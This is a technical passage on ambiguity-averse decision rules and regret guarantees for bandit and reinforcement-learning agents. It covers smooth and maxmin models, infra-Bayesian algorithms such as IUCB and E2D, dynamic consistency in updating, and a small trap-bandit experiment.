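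Looking only one round ahead is part of the problem. An expected-reward agent with the same short horizon does try U, but it gives up as soon as failures outnumber successes, because U's average is then 0.42. If U's true rate is 0.7, this happens in 3/7 of runs (about 43%). Ambiguity aversion raises this share to 100%.

An arm's Gittins index is the sure payment per round that would make an agent that plans ahead indifferent between taking the payment and trying the arm with the option to stop. Anderson (2012) showed that ambiguity-averse agents have indexes below the optimal level, so they appear to undervalue what they would learn from experimenting. But they are willing to pay more than ambiguity-neutral agents to learn an arm's true average. In a single round of the example, the square-root agent would pay about 0.104 to be told U's success rate before choosing, while an expected-reward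 agent would pay 0.09.

A longer horizon can change the choice. Over two rounds, the agent could try U once, then stay with it after a success or switch to K after a failure. The expected total is 1.334 if U's success rate is 0.7 and 0.726 if it is 0.3. Averaging the square roots of these totals and squaring the result gives the plan a value of about 1.007, compared with 0.96 for playing K twice, so the agent tries U.

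Some ambiguity-averse agents refuse U even when they plan ahead. With the exponential φ applied to the total and α above about 3.9, an agent that can't randomize refuses U however many rounds remain. If U's rate is 0.3, each pull lowers the expected total by 0.18, and because this φ has an upper limit, no gain in the other case can make up for the loss. A maxmin agent that considers both rates possible also always refuses U, since it looks only at the case in which U is worse.

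Randomizing can also lead a smooth agent to explore. Suppose the agent can choose the probability q of playing U, and the program averages over this randomization before applying φ. When q is small, the average reward rises in proportion to q, while the ambiguity discount grows only with q². Even when it considers a single round, the square-root agent does best with q of about 0.48, which gives a value of 0.485. The maxmin agent still chooses q = 0.

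### What twenty pulls change

Now suppose the designer makes the agent pull U twenty times, and 14 pulls succeed. This result is (0.7/0.3)⁸, or about 879, times as likely if U's rate is 0.7 as if it is 0.3, so the weight on 0.7 rises from 0.5 to 0.9989. For the square root, the discount is exactly

w(1 − w)(√0.7 − √0.3)²,

where w is the weight on 0.7. It falls from 0.021 to about 0.0001.

| Rule | Value of U at the start | Value after 14 successes in 20 |
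|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.500 | 0.6995 |
| Smooth, square root | 0.479 | 0.6995 |
| Smooth, exponential, α = 10 | 0.367 | 0.694 |
| Smooth, exponential, α = 100 | 0.307 | 0.368 |
| Maxmin, prior weight on 0.7 from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.340 | 0.696 |
| Maxmin, every prior weight from 0 to 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

Each maxmin agent in the table has a set of priors and applies Bayes' rule to each one separately. When every prior in the set gives the true rate at least a 10% chance, the priors converge as data accumulate. The set in the last row includes a prior that is certain of 0.3. Bayes' rule can't raise a weight of zero, so this prior never changes and U stays at 0.3. A designer who wants the set to shrink has to leave such priors out or discard those that predict the data badly.

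A very high α also delays learning. The exponential agent keeps a large discount until the logarithm of the evidence ratio exceeds α times the gap between the two success rates. If those rates are 0.7 and 0.3, and U's true rate is 0.7, each pull adds about 0.34 to the logarithm on average. With α = 100, the logarithm must exceed 40, which takes about 120 pulls.

### When the law can change between draws

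The data removed the discount because U's law was fixed. In *Learning Under Ambiguity*, Epstein and Schneider (2007) compare this case with one in which part of the ambiguity remains. Each of their urns holds five black or white balls, and a coin toss decides the colour of one of them. The agent knows only that the other four include at least one ball of each colour. In the first scenario, the agent draws from the same urn every time and puts the ball back after each draw. In the second, the ball decided by the coin toss keeps its colour, but a new administrator chooses the other four before each draw, without knowing what came before.

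The two scenarios look the same before the first draw, but they differ after a long series of draws in which 80% are black. If the urn is fixed, four of its five balls must be black, so a bet that pays 1 on black is worth 0.8. If the urns change, the agent can infer that the coin ball is black, because if it were white, at most 60% of the draws would be black. But the next urn might contain only one other black ball, so a maxmin agent values the same bet at 0.4.

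Epstein and Schneider represent this kind of learning with a set of parameters, a set of priors over them, and several possible laws for each parameter. In the terms used earlier, their parameters are imprecise hypotheses. They prove that, under regularity conditions, the agent's beliefs concentrate on one parameter value. Ambiguity about the features that keep changing can still remain forever. They credit Marinacci (2002) with showing that ambiguity disappears in the limit when all draws come from one unchanging urn.

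A smooth agent whose hypotheses are all fixed proportions would value the bet at about 0.8 in both scenarios. None of its hypotheses allows the urn to change, so it is equally confident in both, although the data justify that confidence in only one. A more concave φ wouldn't correct this, because φ has almost no effect once nearly all the weight is on one hypothesis.

Epstein and Schneider also apply their model to investors, who buy more stocks as their confidence grows. Unlike a bandit agent, these investors can observe the returns of stocks they don't own, so their caution doesn't stop them from learning.

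### When the update rule preserves ambiguity

Ambiguity can also persist under a fixed law because of how the agent updates its beliefs. Zimper (2011), in *Do Bayesians learn their way out of ambiguity?*, studies agents that don't fully trust their probabilities. For an event E that is neither certain nor impossible, such an agent uses the decision weight

δγ + (1 − δ)P(E),

where δ is its degree of distrust and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more optimistic agents. Under a rule called full Bayesian updating, data D change δ to

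δ / (δ + (1 − δ)P(D)).

Since P(D) is below 1, distrust increases with every informative observation. If an agent starts with δ = 1% and the earlier beliefs about U, a particular sequence of 14 successes and 6 failures raises its δ to 99.98%. Zimper's explanation is that any long series of observations was very unlikely in advance, and unlikely data make the agent trust its probabilities less. The ordinary probability P still converges to the truth, but it has almost no weight in the agent's decisions.

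Zimper finds that ambiguity also increases under two other rules, one optimistic and one pessimistic. It drops to zero after a single observation under a fourth rule, from Sarin and Wakker. An agent using this fourth rule sticks to its original plan, but may abandon it partway under the other three. Zimper still considers the fourth rule unrealistic for people, who may remain ambiguity-averse after one observation.

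Zimper calls the use of several laws per parameter ad hoc, but Epstein and Schneider's approach seems better for a machine. Using several laws per parameter is a claim about the environment that may be true or false. Under full Bayesian updating, by contrast, distrust grows even when the law is fixed, and how much it grows depends on how the program records its data. If the agent in the example stored only the number of successes and not their order, its δ would be about 10% instead of 99.98%.

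### Can φ and μ be told apart?

Klibanoff and colleagues claim that their model separates ambiguity, which μ describes, from the agent's attitude to it, which φ describes. If that is right, a designer could measure a client's φ with simple bets and use it in an investment program with a different μ.

Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, disputes this with a pair of urns. The first holds 90 balls, of which 30 are labeled r and the other 60 are labeled b or g in unknown proportion. A ball drawn from it determines the contents of the second urn, which always holds one red ball, plus one blue and one green if the draw is r, two blue if it is b, or two green if it is g. The agent then learns that the first urn has at least 20 balls of each label. This reduces the ambiguity, so a bet on blue from the second urn should become more attractive. But by symmetry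 the agent gives b and g equal weight before and after the news, so μ stays the same. Only a change in φ could then explain the bet's higher value, but φ is supposed to be a stable trait of the agent. Epstein concludes that nobody can measure φ in one setting and apply it in another.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that Epstein's list has too few laws to represent the new information. They treat each possible composition of the first urn as a separate law. In their version, this urn has six balls, two labelled r and four labelled b or g. Its five possible compositions give blue a probability of 5/9, 4/9, 1/3, 2/9 or 1/9. Learning that there is at least one b and one g rules out the first and last. With a square-root φ and equal weights, this raises the value of a bet on blue from 0.312 to 0.327 without any change in φ.

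Their reply resolves this example, but it also shows that the agent's valuations depend heavily on what the designer counts as a law. Suppose the agent knows that a fair coin decided whether U's rate was 0.3 or 0.7. On Klibanoff and colleagues' account, there is no ambiguity, so the first pull is worth 0.5. A program that applies φ whatever the source of its probabilities for 0.3 and 0.7 would still value the pull at 0.479, marking down a compound lottery with known odds as the two-step CVaR agent did.

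The two sides also disagree about randomizing between independent unknown arms. If a coin toss decides which of two arms like U to play, the square-root agent values the toss at about 0.490, more than either arm alone and more than K. Epstein argues that bets on unrelated urns don't hedge each other, so an agent that randomizes only to hedge ambiguity should be indifferent to the toss. Klibanoff and colleagues compare the toss to diversifying a portfolio, because it halves the agent's exposure to each unknown arm. They cite an experiment by Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji in which ambiguity-averse people tended to prefer the mixture. A maxmin agent gains nothing from the toss, because both arms might have a rate of 0.3.

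Epstein points out that ordinary bets don't uniquely determine φ or μ. For example, an agent that considers success rates of 0.4 and 0.6 equally likely but is about four times as ambiguity-averse also values a bet on U, or against it, at 0.479. Klibanoff and colleagues determine φ and μ uniquely by adding bets on which law is true, but Epstein notes that such choices are hard to observe outside a laboratory.

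Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the smooth model from preferences over ordinary acts alone. They also study the special case in which the agent believes that data can reveal the true law. A bandit arm with a fixed law fits this case because a bet that more than half of the next ten thousand pulls of U will succeed is practically a bet that its rate is 0.7. Learning also separates the two agents that initially valued U at 0.479. After 14 successes in 20 pulls, the agent that considered rates of 0.3 and 0.7 values U at about 0.70, and the other values it at about 0.59.

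### What a regret bound has to say about exploration

Suppose each hypothesis assigns every arm one fixed outcome distribution. Once the agent knows the true hypothesis, φ does not affect which arm is best, so the benchmark is the arm with the highest expected utility, as in an ordinary bandit problem. If the agent collects enough data to identify that arm, a regret bound for a smooth agent becomes an expected-utility bound in the long run.

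A useful theorem has to prove that the agent does so. It must specify how often the agent tries an arm that it currently values less than another, and whether planning, randomization or an optimistic bonus makes it try that arm. A proof that assumes the agent's beliefs converge leaves out the step at which the square-root agent failed.

Exploring U risks far less reward than ignoring it. By the same lower-bound argument as for risk-averse bandits, an agent that performs well whether U's rate is 0.3 or 0.7 must pull U about ln N / 0.34 times in N rounds when the rate is 0.3. Over a million rounds, that is about 41 pulls and a loss of about 7 in reward. An agent that never explores U loses 220,000 if the rate is 0.7.

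An ordinary regret bound that holds for every law also gives a guarantee for any smooth agent. Let m(P) be the expected reward of the best arm under P, and suppose an algorithm's expected regret over N rounds is at most B whatever the law. Its expected total is then at least N × m(P) − B under each P. Since φ is increasing, the smooth value of the algorithm's total reward is at least

sum over laws P of μ(P) × φ(N × m(P) − B).

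The designer can therefore use an algorithm such as UCB without knowing φ or μ.

The converse is much weaker, because a smooth value can be close to that of full knowledge even when regret is large under an unlikely law. Suppose the agent assigns a weight of 0.001 to a rate of 0.7. By the square-root criterion, playing K forever falls short of full knowledge by 0.0002 per round, but if the rate is 0.7, the agent loses 0.22 per round.

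## Reading an infra-Bayesian regret guarantee

Under an imprecise hypothesis, an agent that knows the true hypothesis still doesn't know the probability law that generates its rewards, so it can't tell which arm is best on average. A regret bound therefore needs a new benchmark, and infra-Bayesian theory uses the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees.

### Maximin regret term by term

In Appel and Kosoy's setting, the agent chooses an action in each of N rounds, receives an observation, and computes a reward between 0 and 1 from the two. A hypothesis M assigns each action a closed convex set M(a) of laws over observations. In every round nature picks a law from each set, and its picks may depend on the whole history. The guaranteed value of an action is its lowest expected reward,

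f_M(a) = min over P in M(a) of E_P[reward],

and the regret of an algorithm against M is

maximin regret = max over θ of { N × max over a of f_M(a) − E_θ[total reward] }.

Here θ is a complete rule for nature's choices that always stays within the sets in M. The first term in the braces is the reward that an agent that knew M could guarantee by repeating the best action. The second is the algorithm's expected reward against θ, without taking a worst case. The outer maximum selects the θ that is worst for this algorithm.

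Suppose that under M, arm S always gives a reward of 0.5 and the mean reward of arm R can vary within [0.4, 0.8]. The benchmark is 0.5 per round, the reward from S. If the agent plays R while R's mean stays at 0.6, it earns on average 0.1 per round more than the benchmark, so its regret in that environment is negative. The outer maximum is still never negative, because M always permits an environment in which every action follows its worst permitted law.

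A bound of order √N therefore means the agent's average earnings end up at most slightly below a guaranteed value. It doesn't limit how much more the best available action could have earned. If R's mean is 0.8 in every round, an agent that always plays S has no maximin regret against M, although it earns 0.3 less per round on average than it would by playing R.

Several hypotheses can be true at once, which strengthens the guarantee. An environment in which R's mean is always 0.6 fits both M and the precise hypothesis that R's mean is 0.6. If the class contains both hypotheses and the algorithm has low regret against every hypothesis in the class, the agent's average reward approaches at least 0.6, the higher of the two guaranteed values. Appel used this point to answer Shah's odd-bits example. A designer who wants the agent to benefit from a favorable environment has to include hypotheses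 that describe what makes it favorable.

### Pessimism within a hypothesis, optimism between them

The minimum in an infra-Bayesian regret guarantee covers only the laws that a single hypothesis permits, so the learner does not plan for the worst case over everything it doesn't know, as readers often assume. When it doesn't know which hypothesis is true, an algorithm with a good regret bound has to be optimistic or actively look for information.

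Suppose a class contains two hypotheses, and both give S a sure 0.5. The wide hypothesis allows R any mean in [0.4, 0.8], and the narrow one allows only [0.55, 0.8]. S has the best guaranteed value under the wide hypothesis, 0.5, and R has the best under the narrow one, 0.55. An agent that takes the minimum over both hypotheses values R at 0.4 and plays S forever. If the narrow hypothesis is true, the agent's regret can reach 0.05 per round, or 50,000 over a million rounds.

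An optimistic agent starts with the hypothesis that has the higher guaranteed value, so it plays R. After t plays, it checks whether R's average reward is below 0.55 by more than √(ln N / t). If so, it drops the narrow hypothesis and plays S from then on. The chance of dropping the narrow hypothesis when it is true is at most 1/N over the whole run, by a version of Hoeffding's inequality that allows the distribution of each draw to depend on the past.

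Now suppose that only the wide hypothesis is true and N is a million. If nature sets R's mean to 0.4, the agent switches to S after about 614 plays and has lost about 61 against the benchmark. If the mean is 0.45, the agent needs about 1,380 plays to reject the narrow hypothesis and loses slightly more, about 69. No other behaviour by nature causes an appreciably larger loss, because after t plays of R the agent's shortfall is at most about √(t ln N) − 0.05t, which peaks at ln N / (4 × 0.05), or 69. If nature keeps R's mean at 0.55 or above, the agent will probably never switch, but it also earns more than the benchmark of 0.5.

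The regret here is logarithmic in N because the guaranteed values of R and S differ by a fixed gap of 0.05. For a gap g, the peak is ln N / (4g), which grows too large to be useful as g approaches zero. But whatever the gap, the shortfall can't exceed √(N ln N), which is about 3,700 over a million rounds.

### How IUCB works

Kosoy's algorithm IUCB, which works in cycles, applies the same idea to infinitely many hypotheses. It is an imprecise-probability version of UCB for problems in which every hypothesis consists of linear equations that an arm's outcome distribution must satisfy. The traffic program's two constants fit this form, since each equation sets an expected number of trips equal to an unknown parameter.

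1. Keep a confidence set of hypotheses, which at the start contains the whole class.
2. Find the hypothesis in this set with the highest maximin value, and the arm that attains it.
3. Play that arm repeatedly and record the average outcome since the cycle began.
4. End the cycle when this average is further from the set of laws that the chosen hypothesis permits than chance would plausibly explain. The tolerance shrinks like 1/√τ, where τ is the number of plays in the cycle.
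5. Remove every hypothesis whose equations for this arm the average violates by more than chance allows, then return to step 2.

In the traffic problem, the program would adopt the lowest traffic constants still in its confidence set. It would then choose the light settings that give the shortest wait under the worst split between beach and cinema. A month with too many trips on the crossing road ends the cycle, but a month in which everyone goes to the beach doesn't, because the hypothesis allows it.

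Step 5 very probably keeps the true hypothesis in the confidence set because of convexity. Nature may change the law in every round, but if all its laws for an arm lie in one convex set, their average does too. The average outcome stays close to that average law, and therefore to the set, regardless of nature's strategy.

During a cycle of τ rounds, the average outcome stays close to the set that the chosen hypothesis permits, so the average reward falls below that hypothesis's maximin value by at most about a constant times 1/√τ. Because the agent chooses optimistically, that value is at least as high as the true one, so the cycle adds regret of at most order √τ. Over m cycles and N rounds in total, the regret sums to at most order √(mN). Each completed cycle eliminates a substantial part of the remaining hypotheses, so with finitely many parameters the number of cycles grows only logarithmically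 with N. Total regret is therefore at most of order √N, up to logarithmic factors.

In Appel and Kosoy's notation, the bound is of order

Z² (1 + 1/sine) R √(WN),

where Z is the dimension of the parameter space, W is the number of equations, and R is a kind of condition number for them. The sine measures the angle at which the set of solutions meets the walls of the space of probability distributions. If that angle is shallow, a distribution can almost satisfy the equations and still be far from every distribution that satisfies them exactly. A small violation in step 5 can then go with a large loss of reward. Neither R nor the sine appears in the theory of ordinary linear bandits, so someone who judges such a guarantee should compute both for the class in question.

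Kosoy also proves a bound of order ln N for problems with a positive gap, as in the example with two hypotheses.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

IUCB depends on linear equations. Appel and Kosoy's later method handles more general classes by directly measuring how much reward an agent must give up to find out which hypothesis is true. They adapt the decision-estimation coefficient, which Foster and colleagues introduced for precise hypotheses.

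The agent starts from an estimate M̄, which assigns one law to each action. It measures the distance between two laws by the squared Hellinger distance,

D²(P, Q) = ½ × sum over observations o of (√P(o) − √Q(o))².

The distance from the estimate to a hypothesis is D² between M̄(a) and the nearest law in M(a). It is zero when the estimate lies inside the set, because the hypothesis could then have produced exactly such data. The coefficient is

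dec_ε = min over p of max over w of { E[max over b of f_M(b) − r̄(a)] : E[D²(M̄(a), M(a))] ≤ ε² }.

The agent draws its action a from the distribution p. An imagined opponent puts weights w, totaling at most 1, on the hypotheses M. The quantity r̄(a) is the expected reward of a under the estimate. The opponent looks for hypotheses under which the agent's choice would have high regret, but it can put much weight only on those that the agent's actions would hardly distinguish from the estimate.

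In the earlier class of two, suppose the estimate puts R's mean at 0.45. If the agent plays R with probability p, it gives up 0.05p compared with S. The narrow hypothesis has a guaranteed value 0.05 higher, and its squared distance from the estimate on arm R is about 0.005. The opponent can therefore put a weight of at most ε²/(0.005p) on it, and the coefficient is the lowest value of

0.05p + 0.05 × ε²/(0.005p).

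The best p is about 14ε, and the coefficient is about 1.4ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent plays R in about 14% of rounds even though it estimates that S is better. If it never played R, the opponent could put full weight on the narrow hypothesis, and the agent's regret would be 0.05.

The algorithm Estimations to Decisions, or E2D, repeats this calculation in every round. It updates the estimate, draws an action from the best p, and removes hypotheses whose accumulated distance from past estimates is too large. Its regret is at most

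2N × dec_ε + α + 2Nδ, with ε = √(β/N),

where dec_ε now stands for its highest value over all possible estimates. The guarantee on the estimates may fail with probability δ. When it holds, β limits their total squared distance from the true hypothesis, and α limits how much they overestimate the rewards in total.

A small β implies a small α when the hypotheses are precise, but not when they are imprecise. Appel and Kosoy give the example of an arm that, according to the true hypothesis, pays at least 0.7 on average. If the arm actually pays 0.8 and the agent keeps predicting 0.9, the prediction lies inside the permitted set, so its distance from the set is zero, but the agent overestimates the payoff by 0.1 in every round. For an estimator that just averages past outcomes, the total of such errors can grow in proportion to N.

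The estimator limits such errors by imitating a prediction market. Each hypothesis corresponds to a bettor who profits if the market's odds are far from the laws that the hypothesis permits. Another bettor profits if the market overestimates rewards. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant whatever happens. No bettor can profit reliably, because its wealth would eventually exceed the total. This limits both kinds of error. For a finite class, β is the logarithm of twice the number of hypotheses divided by δ, and α is of order √N up to a logarithmic factor.

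For the class of two, with a million rounds and δ of one in a million, these formulas give a regret bound of about 18,000, while the optimistic test described earlier lost about 69. The general theorem is useful because it applies to classes for which nobody has a simple test, but a designer can learn little about a small problem from its constants.

The coefficient also shows which classes an agent can't learn efficiently. If it shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm has regret of order N^q for any q below 1. If it shrinks like a power of ε and the estimator's errors grow slowly enough, E2D achieves regret of order N^q for some q below 1. The exact rate remains uncertain because the upper and lower bounds differ. If the coefficient shrinks like √ε, for example, the upper bound is of order N^(3/4) and the lower bound is of order √N, ignoring estimation error.

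### The bounds and their computational cost

The same theory covers episodic reinforcement learning. In each episode, an agent takes H steps in an environment with S states and chooses among A actions at each step, while nature picks the distribution of the next state and reward from a permitted set. Appel and Kosoy treat a policy for a whole episode as one action, so N becomes T, the number of episodes. Nature acts as an opponent in a zero-sum game, and the agent doesn't see its moves. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) had already proved a regret bound for such games. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

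| Problem | Source | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linear imprecise bandit | Kosoy | Z² (1 + 1/sine) R √(WN) |
| Linear imprecise bandit with a positive gap | Kosoy | ln N |
| Linear imprecise bandit | Appel and Kosoy | Z (1 + 1/sine) R √(WN) |
| Robust reinforcement learning, finitely many states | *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* | H² (SAT²)^(1/3) |
| Robust reinforcement learning, finitely many states | Appel and Kosoy | H √(S³AT) |

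The new regret bound for reinforcement learning grows like √T in the number of episodes T, instead of T^(2/3), but it depends more heavily on the number of states S. One factor of the episode length H in the older bound comes from a different reward scale, because Appel and Kosoy assume that the guaranteed total reward for an episode is at most 1. On their scale, the new bound is lower than the older one only once T exceeds about S⁷A, where A is the number of actions. With ten states and four actions, that is 40 million episodes. If episodes also last ten steps, the new bound falls below the trivial limit of 1 per episode only after about 400,000 episodes, and the older one after about 40,000.

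E2D is also computationally inefficient, as Appel and Kosoy acknowledge. In every round it has to solve a minimization over distributions on all policies against all remaining hypotheses. With ten states, ten steps and four actions, there are 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10⁶⁰. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves regret of order √T with polynomial factors in H, S and A. They knew of one for zero-sum games, but it requires the agent to observe its opponent's actions, which the agent can't do if the opponent stands for everything the designer couldn't model.

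The statistical guarantee has since improved. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) gives a regret bound of order H^(3/2) S √(AK) for K episodes against arbitrary opponents whose actions the learner never sees. The dependence on the number of states falls from S^(3/2) to S, and the benchmark is stronger than the value of the game. A regret bound alone doesn't determine whether the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

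### Why not compare with the best action in hindsight?

Adversarial bandit algorithms are usually compared with the best single action in hindsight. This benchmark is stricter than a guaranteed value, but it becomes unattainable in problems with several steps. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* shows that for every algorithm there are environments in which regret against the best policy in hindsight, over T episodes of H steps each, is at least of order √(2^H T), or T if that is smaller. With 30 steps per episode, regret can therefore grow in proportion to T for about a billion episodes.

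A matching game from *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) shows how this happens. In each episode, the opponent produces H random bits, one per step. The agent earns 1 if its last action equals the opponent's last bit and 0 otherwise. No strategy can average more than one half, because the last bit is a fair coin toss. But the first H − 1 bits identify most episodes uniquely, so a policy chosen in hindsight can use them to look up the last bit. With fewer than 2^(H−2) episodes, this policy beats every learner by at least a quarter per episode. It only fits noise, and nobody could have chosen it in advance. The guaranteed value of the game is one half, so every learner has zero maximin regret.

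Comparing an agent with the best policy in hindsight also stops making sense when nature reacts to the agent. Suppose we ask which of a household robot's routines would have worked best last year, given what the residents did. If the robot had followed another routine, the residents would have behaved differently. The guaranteed value avoids this problem because it covers every reaction the hypothesis permits.

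### Updating without reversing the plan

In these theorems, the agent commits to a policy for the whole episode. An agent that reconsiders its policy partway through needs an update rule, and critics of maxmin object that the obvious rule makes the agent abandon its own plans.

Ellsberg's urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones gives a two-step example. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent receives $100. Otherwise the agent chooses red or black to bet on and receives $100 if that color was drawn. Before the draw, planning to bet on red amounts to the earlier bet on "red or yellow", worth $33.33 to a maxmin agent, and planning to bet on black amounts to "black or yellow", worth $66.67. The agent therefore plans to bet on black.

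Now the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it applies Bayes' rule to every law in its set separately, the probability of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3 and that of red anything from 1/3 to 1. The bet on black is now worth $0 and the bet on red $33.33, so the agent switches to red, even though its plan had already allowed for this observation. An agent that foresees the switch would pay up to $33.33 beforehand to have someone hold it to the bet on black.

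The reversal happens because Bayes' rule discards the yellow branch. Black was attractive as a hedge: in urns with few black balls, there are many yellow ones, and yellow also pays. The infra-Bayesian update keeps this information in the constant b that accompanies each scaled measure m. After an observation L,

(m, b) becomes (m restricted to L, b + the reward that m assigns to the branches L excludes).

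Suppose the probability of black is q. The restricted measure assigns 1/3 to red and q to black, and yellow contributes an offset of $100 × (2/3 − q). The bet on black is then worth 100q + 100(2/3 − q), which is $66.67 for every q. The bet on red is worth 33.33 + 100(2/3 − q), which has a minimum of $33.33 at q = 2/3.

| Evaluation | Bet on red | Bet on black | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan before the draw | $33.33 | $66.67 | Black |
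| After "not yellow", Bayes' rule for each law | $33.33 | $0 | Red |
| After "not yellow", infra-Bayesian update | $33.33 | $66.67 | Black |

A final step rescales the set so that constant rewards of 0 and 1 keep their values. This doesn't affect the ranking, and in this example it leaves the set unchanged. The infradistribution was crisp before the draw, but afterwards some scales are below 1 and some offsets are above 0, so an agent that can store only credal sets can't carry out this update.

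The drawback is that the agent's beliefs after an observation depend on rewards it can no longer receive. If yellow had paid nothing, all the offsets would be zero, and the agent would plan to bet on red and then do so. Two agents with the same evidence about the same urn can therefore choose different colours because of a prize neither can still win, which some decision theorists regard as irrational.

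Another remedy keeps Bayes' rule but enlarges the credal set until the plan and the later choice agree. The agent would treat the probability of yellow and the split among the other colours as unrelated. The enlarged set then contains a probability distribution under which every ball is red, although the agent knows that exactly 30 are. The update is simpler, but before the draw the agent would value "black or yellow" at $0, even though it knows the probability is two in three.

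For a learning agent, the infra-Bayesian reply seems better because a regret bound covers the whole run from the start, and an agent that reverses its plans can lose a guarantee it already had. The reply doesn't help if the original set was wrong, because consistency then commits the agent to a bad plan.

IUCB and E2D remove hypotheses that fit the data badly instead of using this update, so their regret bounds don't automatically extend to an agent that uses it.

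### A first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small agent built with the infra-Bayesian update. An infradistribution contains infinitely many pairs of a measure and an offset, but only its corner points can determine a worst case, so the agent stores only those. The update is linear and creates no new corners. In the urn example, two pairs would be enough, one for an urn without black balls and one for an urn without yellow balls.

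The program can combine hypotheses in a classical mixture, which averages them with prior weights, or in a Knightian mixture, which takes the union of their sets and evaluates it by the worst case. With a single measure, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test bandits, which confirms that the code reduces to Bayes' rule in this case.

One experiment used two arms whose success probabilities could change at every step, the first within [0.3, 0.7] and the second within [0.4, 0.8]. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second arm, which guarantees a success probability of at least 0.4 per round. The Bayesian agents in the comparison were each certain that the probabilities lay at one particular corner of the permitted region, and those that believed the first arm was better could end up with a success probability of 0.3. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian with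 a uniform prior over the region would also play the second arm. The experiment therefore shows the danger of a badly chosen prior and involves no learning. The infra-Bayesian agent would keep playing the second arm even if the success probabilities were 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second in every round, which is correct if they can change at any time.

The second experiment, the trap bandit, does involve learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky for the whole run. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent averaged over which arm was which but took the worst case over whether the world was safe or risky. Aryal and colleagues measured regret against the best policy for an agent that knows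 the true world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% prior on risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

These Bayesian agents always choose the action with the highest expected reward. A version that uses Thompson sampling did about as badly under the wrong prior, with a median regret of 595.2.

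The numbers fit runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull of the trapped arm. Such a pull then has an expected reward of −9.3, against 0.3 for the other arm, so each one adds 9.6 to the regret. The median infra-Bayesian run in risky worlds contained one such pull. In safe worlds, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret, so a median regret of 39.6 means the agent chose the worse arm in 99 of 100 rounds. It used its data to work out which arm gave a reward more often and then avoided it.

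The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage over the Bayesian agent in risky worlds depends on a severe error in the Bayesian's prior. Once an agent knows which arm gives more reward, pulling it gains 0.4 if the world is safe and loses 9.6 if it is risky. Avoiding that arm therefore has the higher expected reward whenever the probability of a risky world is above 4%. The badly prepared Bayesian started with that probability at 1%. With a prior of 10%, it would have been about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent.

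The loss in safe worlds comes from how the designers divided the uncertainty. Whether the world is safe is fixed for the whole run, and pulling the better-paying arm provides evidence about it, so it belongs among the things an agent can learn. Aryal and colleagues instead made it part of the worst case. The agent therefore avoids the only arm that could show the world to be safe, just as the early maxmin agent never tried R.

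With "safe" and "risky" as separate hypotheses, an optimistic agent would pull the higher-reward arm until the first −1,000 and then stop. In a risky world, it would lose about 960 on average in a long run. The cautious agent loses 0.4 per round in a safe world, which adds up to 960 after 2,400 rounds and 400,000 after a million. Over only 100 rounds, however, the cautious agent loses at most 40 in a safe world, and the 95th percentile of its regret was 144 when 99% of worlds were risky. The optimistic agent would lose about 609 on average over 100 rounds in a risky world. The experiment's design was therefore reasonable for its short runs but would be a poor model for a long one. The calculation would also change if a catastrophe ended the run or did lasting damage, because the optimistic agent has to suffer one catastrophe to learn that the world is risky.

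Aryal and colleagues describe the program as a proof of concept. It handles only finitely many outcomes, small sets of hypotheses, and problems without states. They leave continuous states, large classes and function approximation to future work, and acknowledge that the program's regret bounds remain linear. The trap bandit shows why, since the agent's regret against the "safe" hypothesis grows by 0.4 in almost every round. The √N guarantees of IUCB and E2D don't apply to this agent, although all three maximize a worst case over sets of laws.

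## Checking whether a regret guarantee carries over

Every regret bound limits the difference between a benchmark, which is what a better-informed agent would achieve, and a credit, which is what the theorem counts as the learner's performance. A designer may find a bound on one such difference but need a bound on another. The designer can usually tell whether the first bound helps with the second by answering four questions.

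1. Which functional turns a law into a number: the mean, a risk measure, or an expected utility?
2. Which laws may nature use, and what may it react to?
3. What is the benchmark?
4. What does the theorem credit the agent with?

| Guarantee | Functional | Laws nature may use | Benchmark | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret (UCB) | Mean | One fixed law per arm | Mean of the best arm | Mean of the arm played |
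| Risk regret (CVaR-UCB) | CVaR | One fixed law per arm | CVaR of the best arm | CVaR of the arm played |
| Adversarial regret | Mean | Any, depending on the history | Best single arm in hindsight | Expected reward earned |
| Maximin regret (IUCB, E2D) | Mean | Any that the true hypothesis permits | Highest guaranteed mean | Expected reward earned |

Suppose the designer has a bound on regret A and wants one on regret B. The bound carries over if A covers every environment that B covers, A's benchmark is at least as high as B's, and A's credit is no higher than B's, because regret B is then never larger than regret A. If one of these conditions fails, the bound may still carry over, but the designer needs a separate argument to show it.

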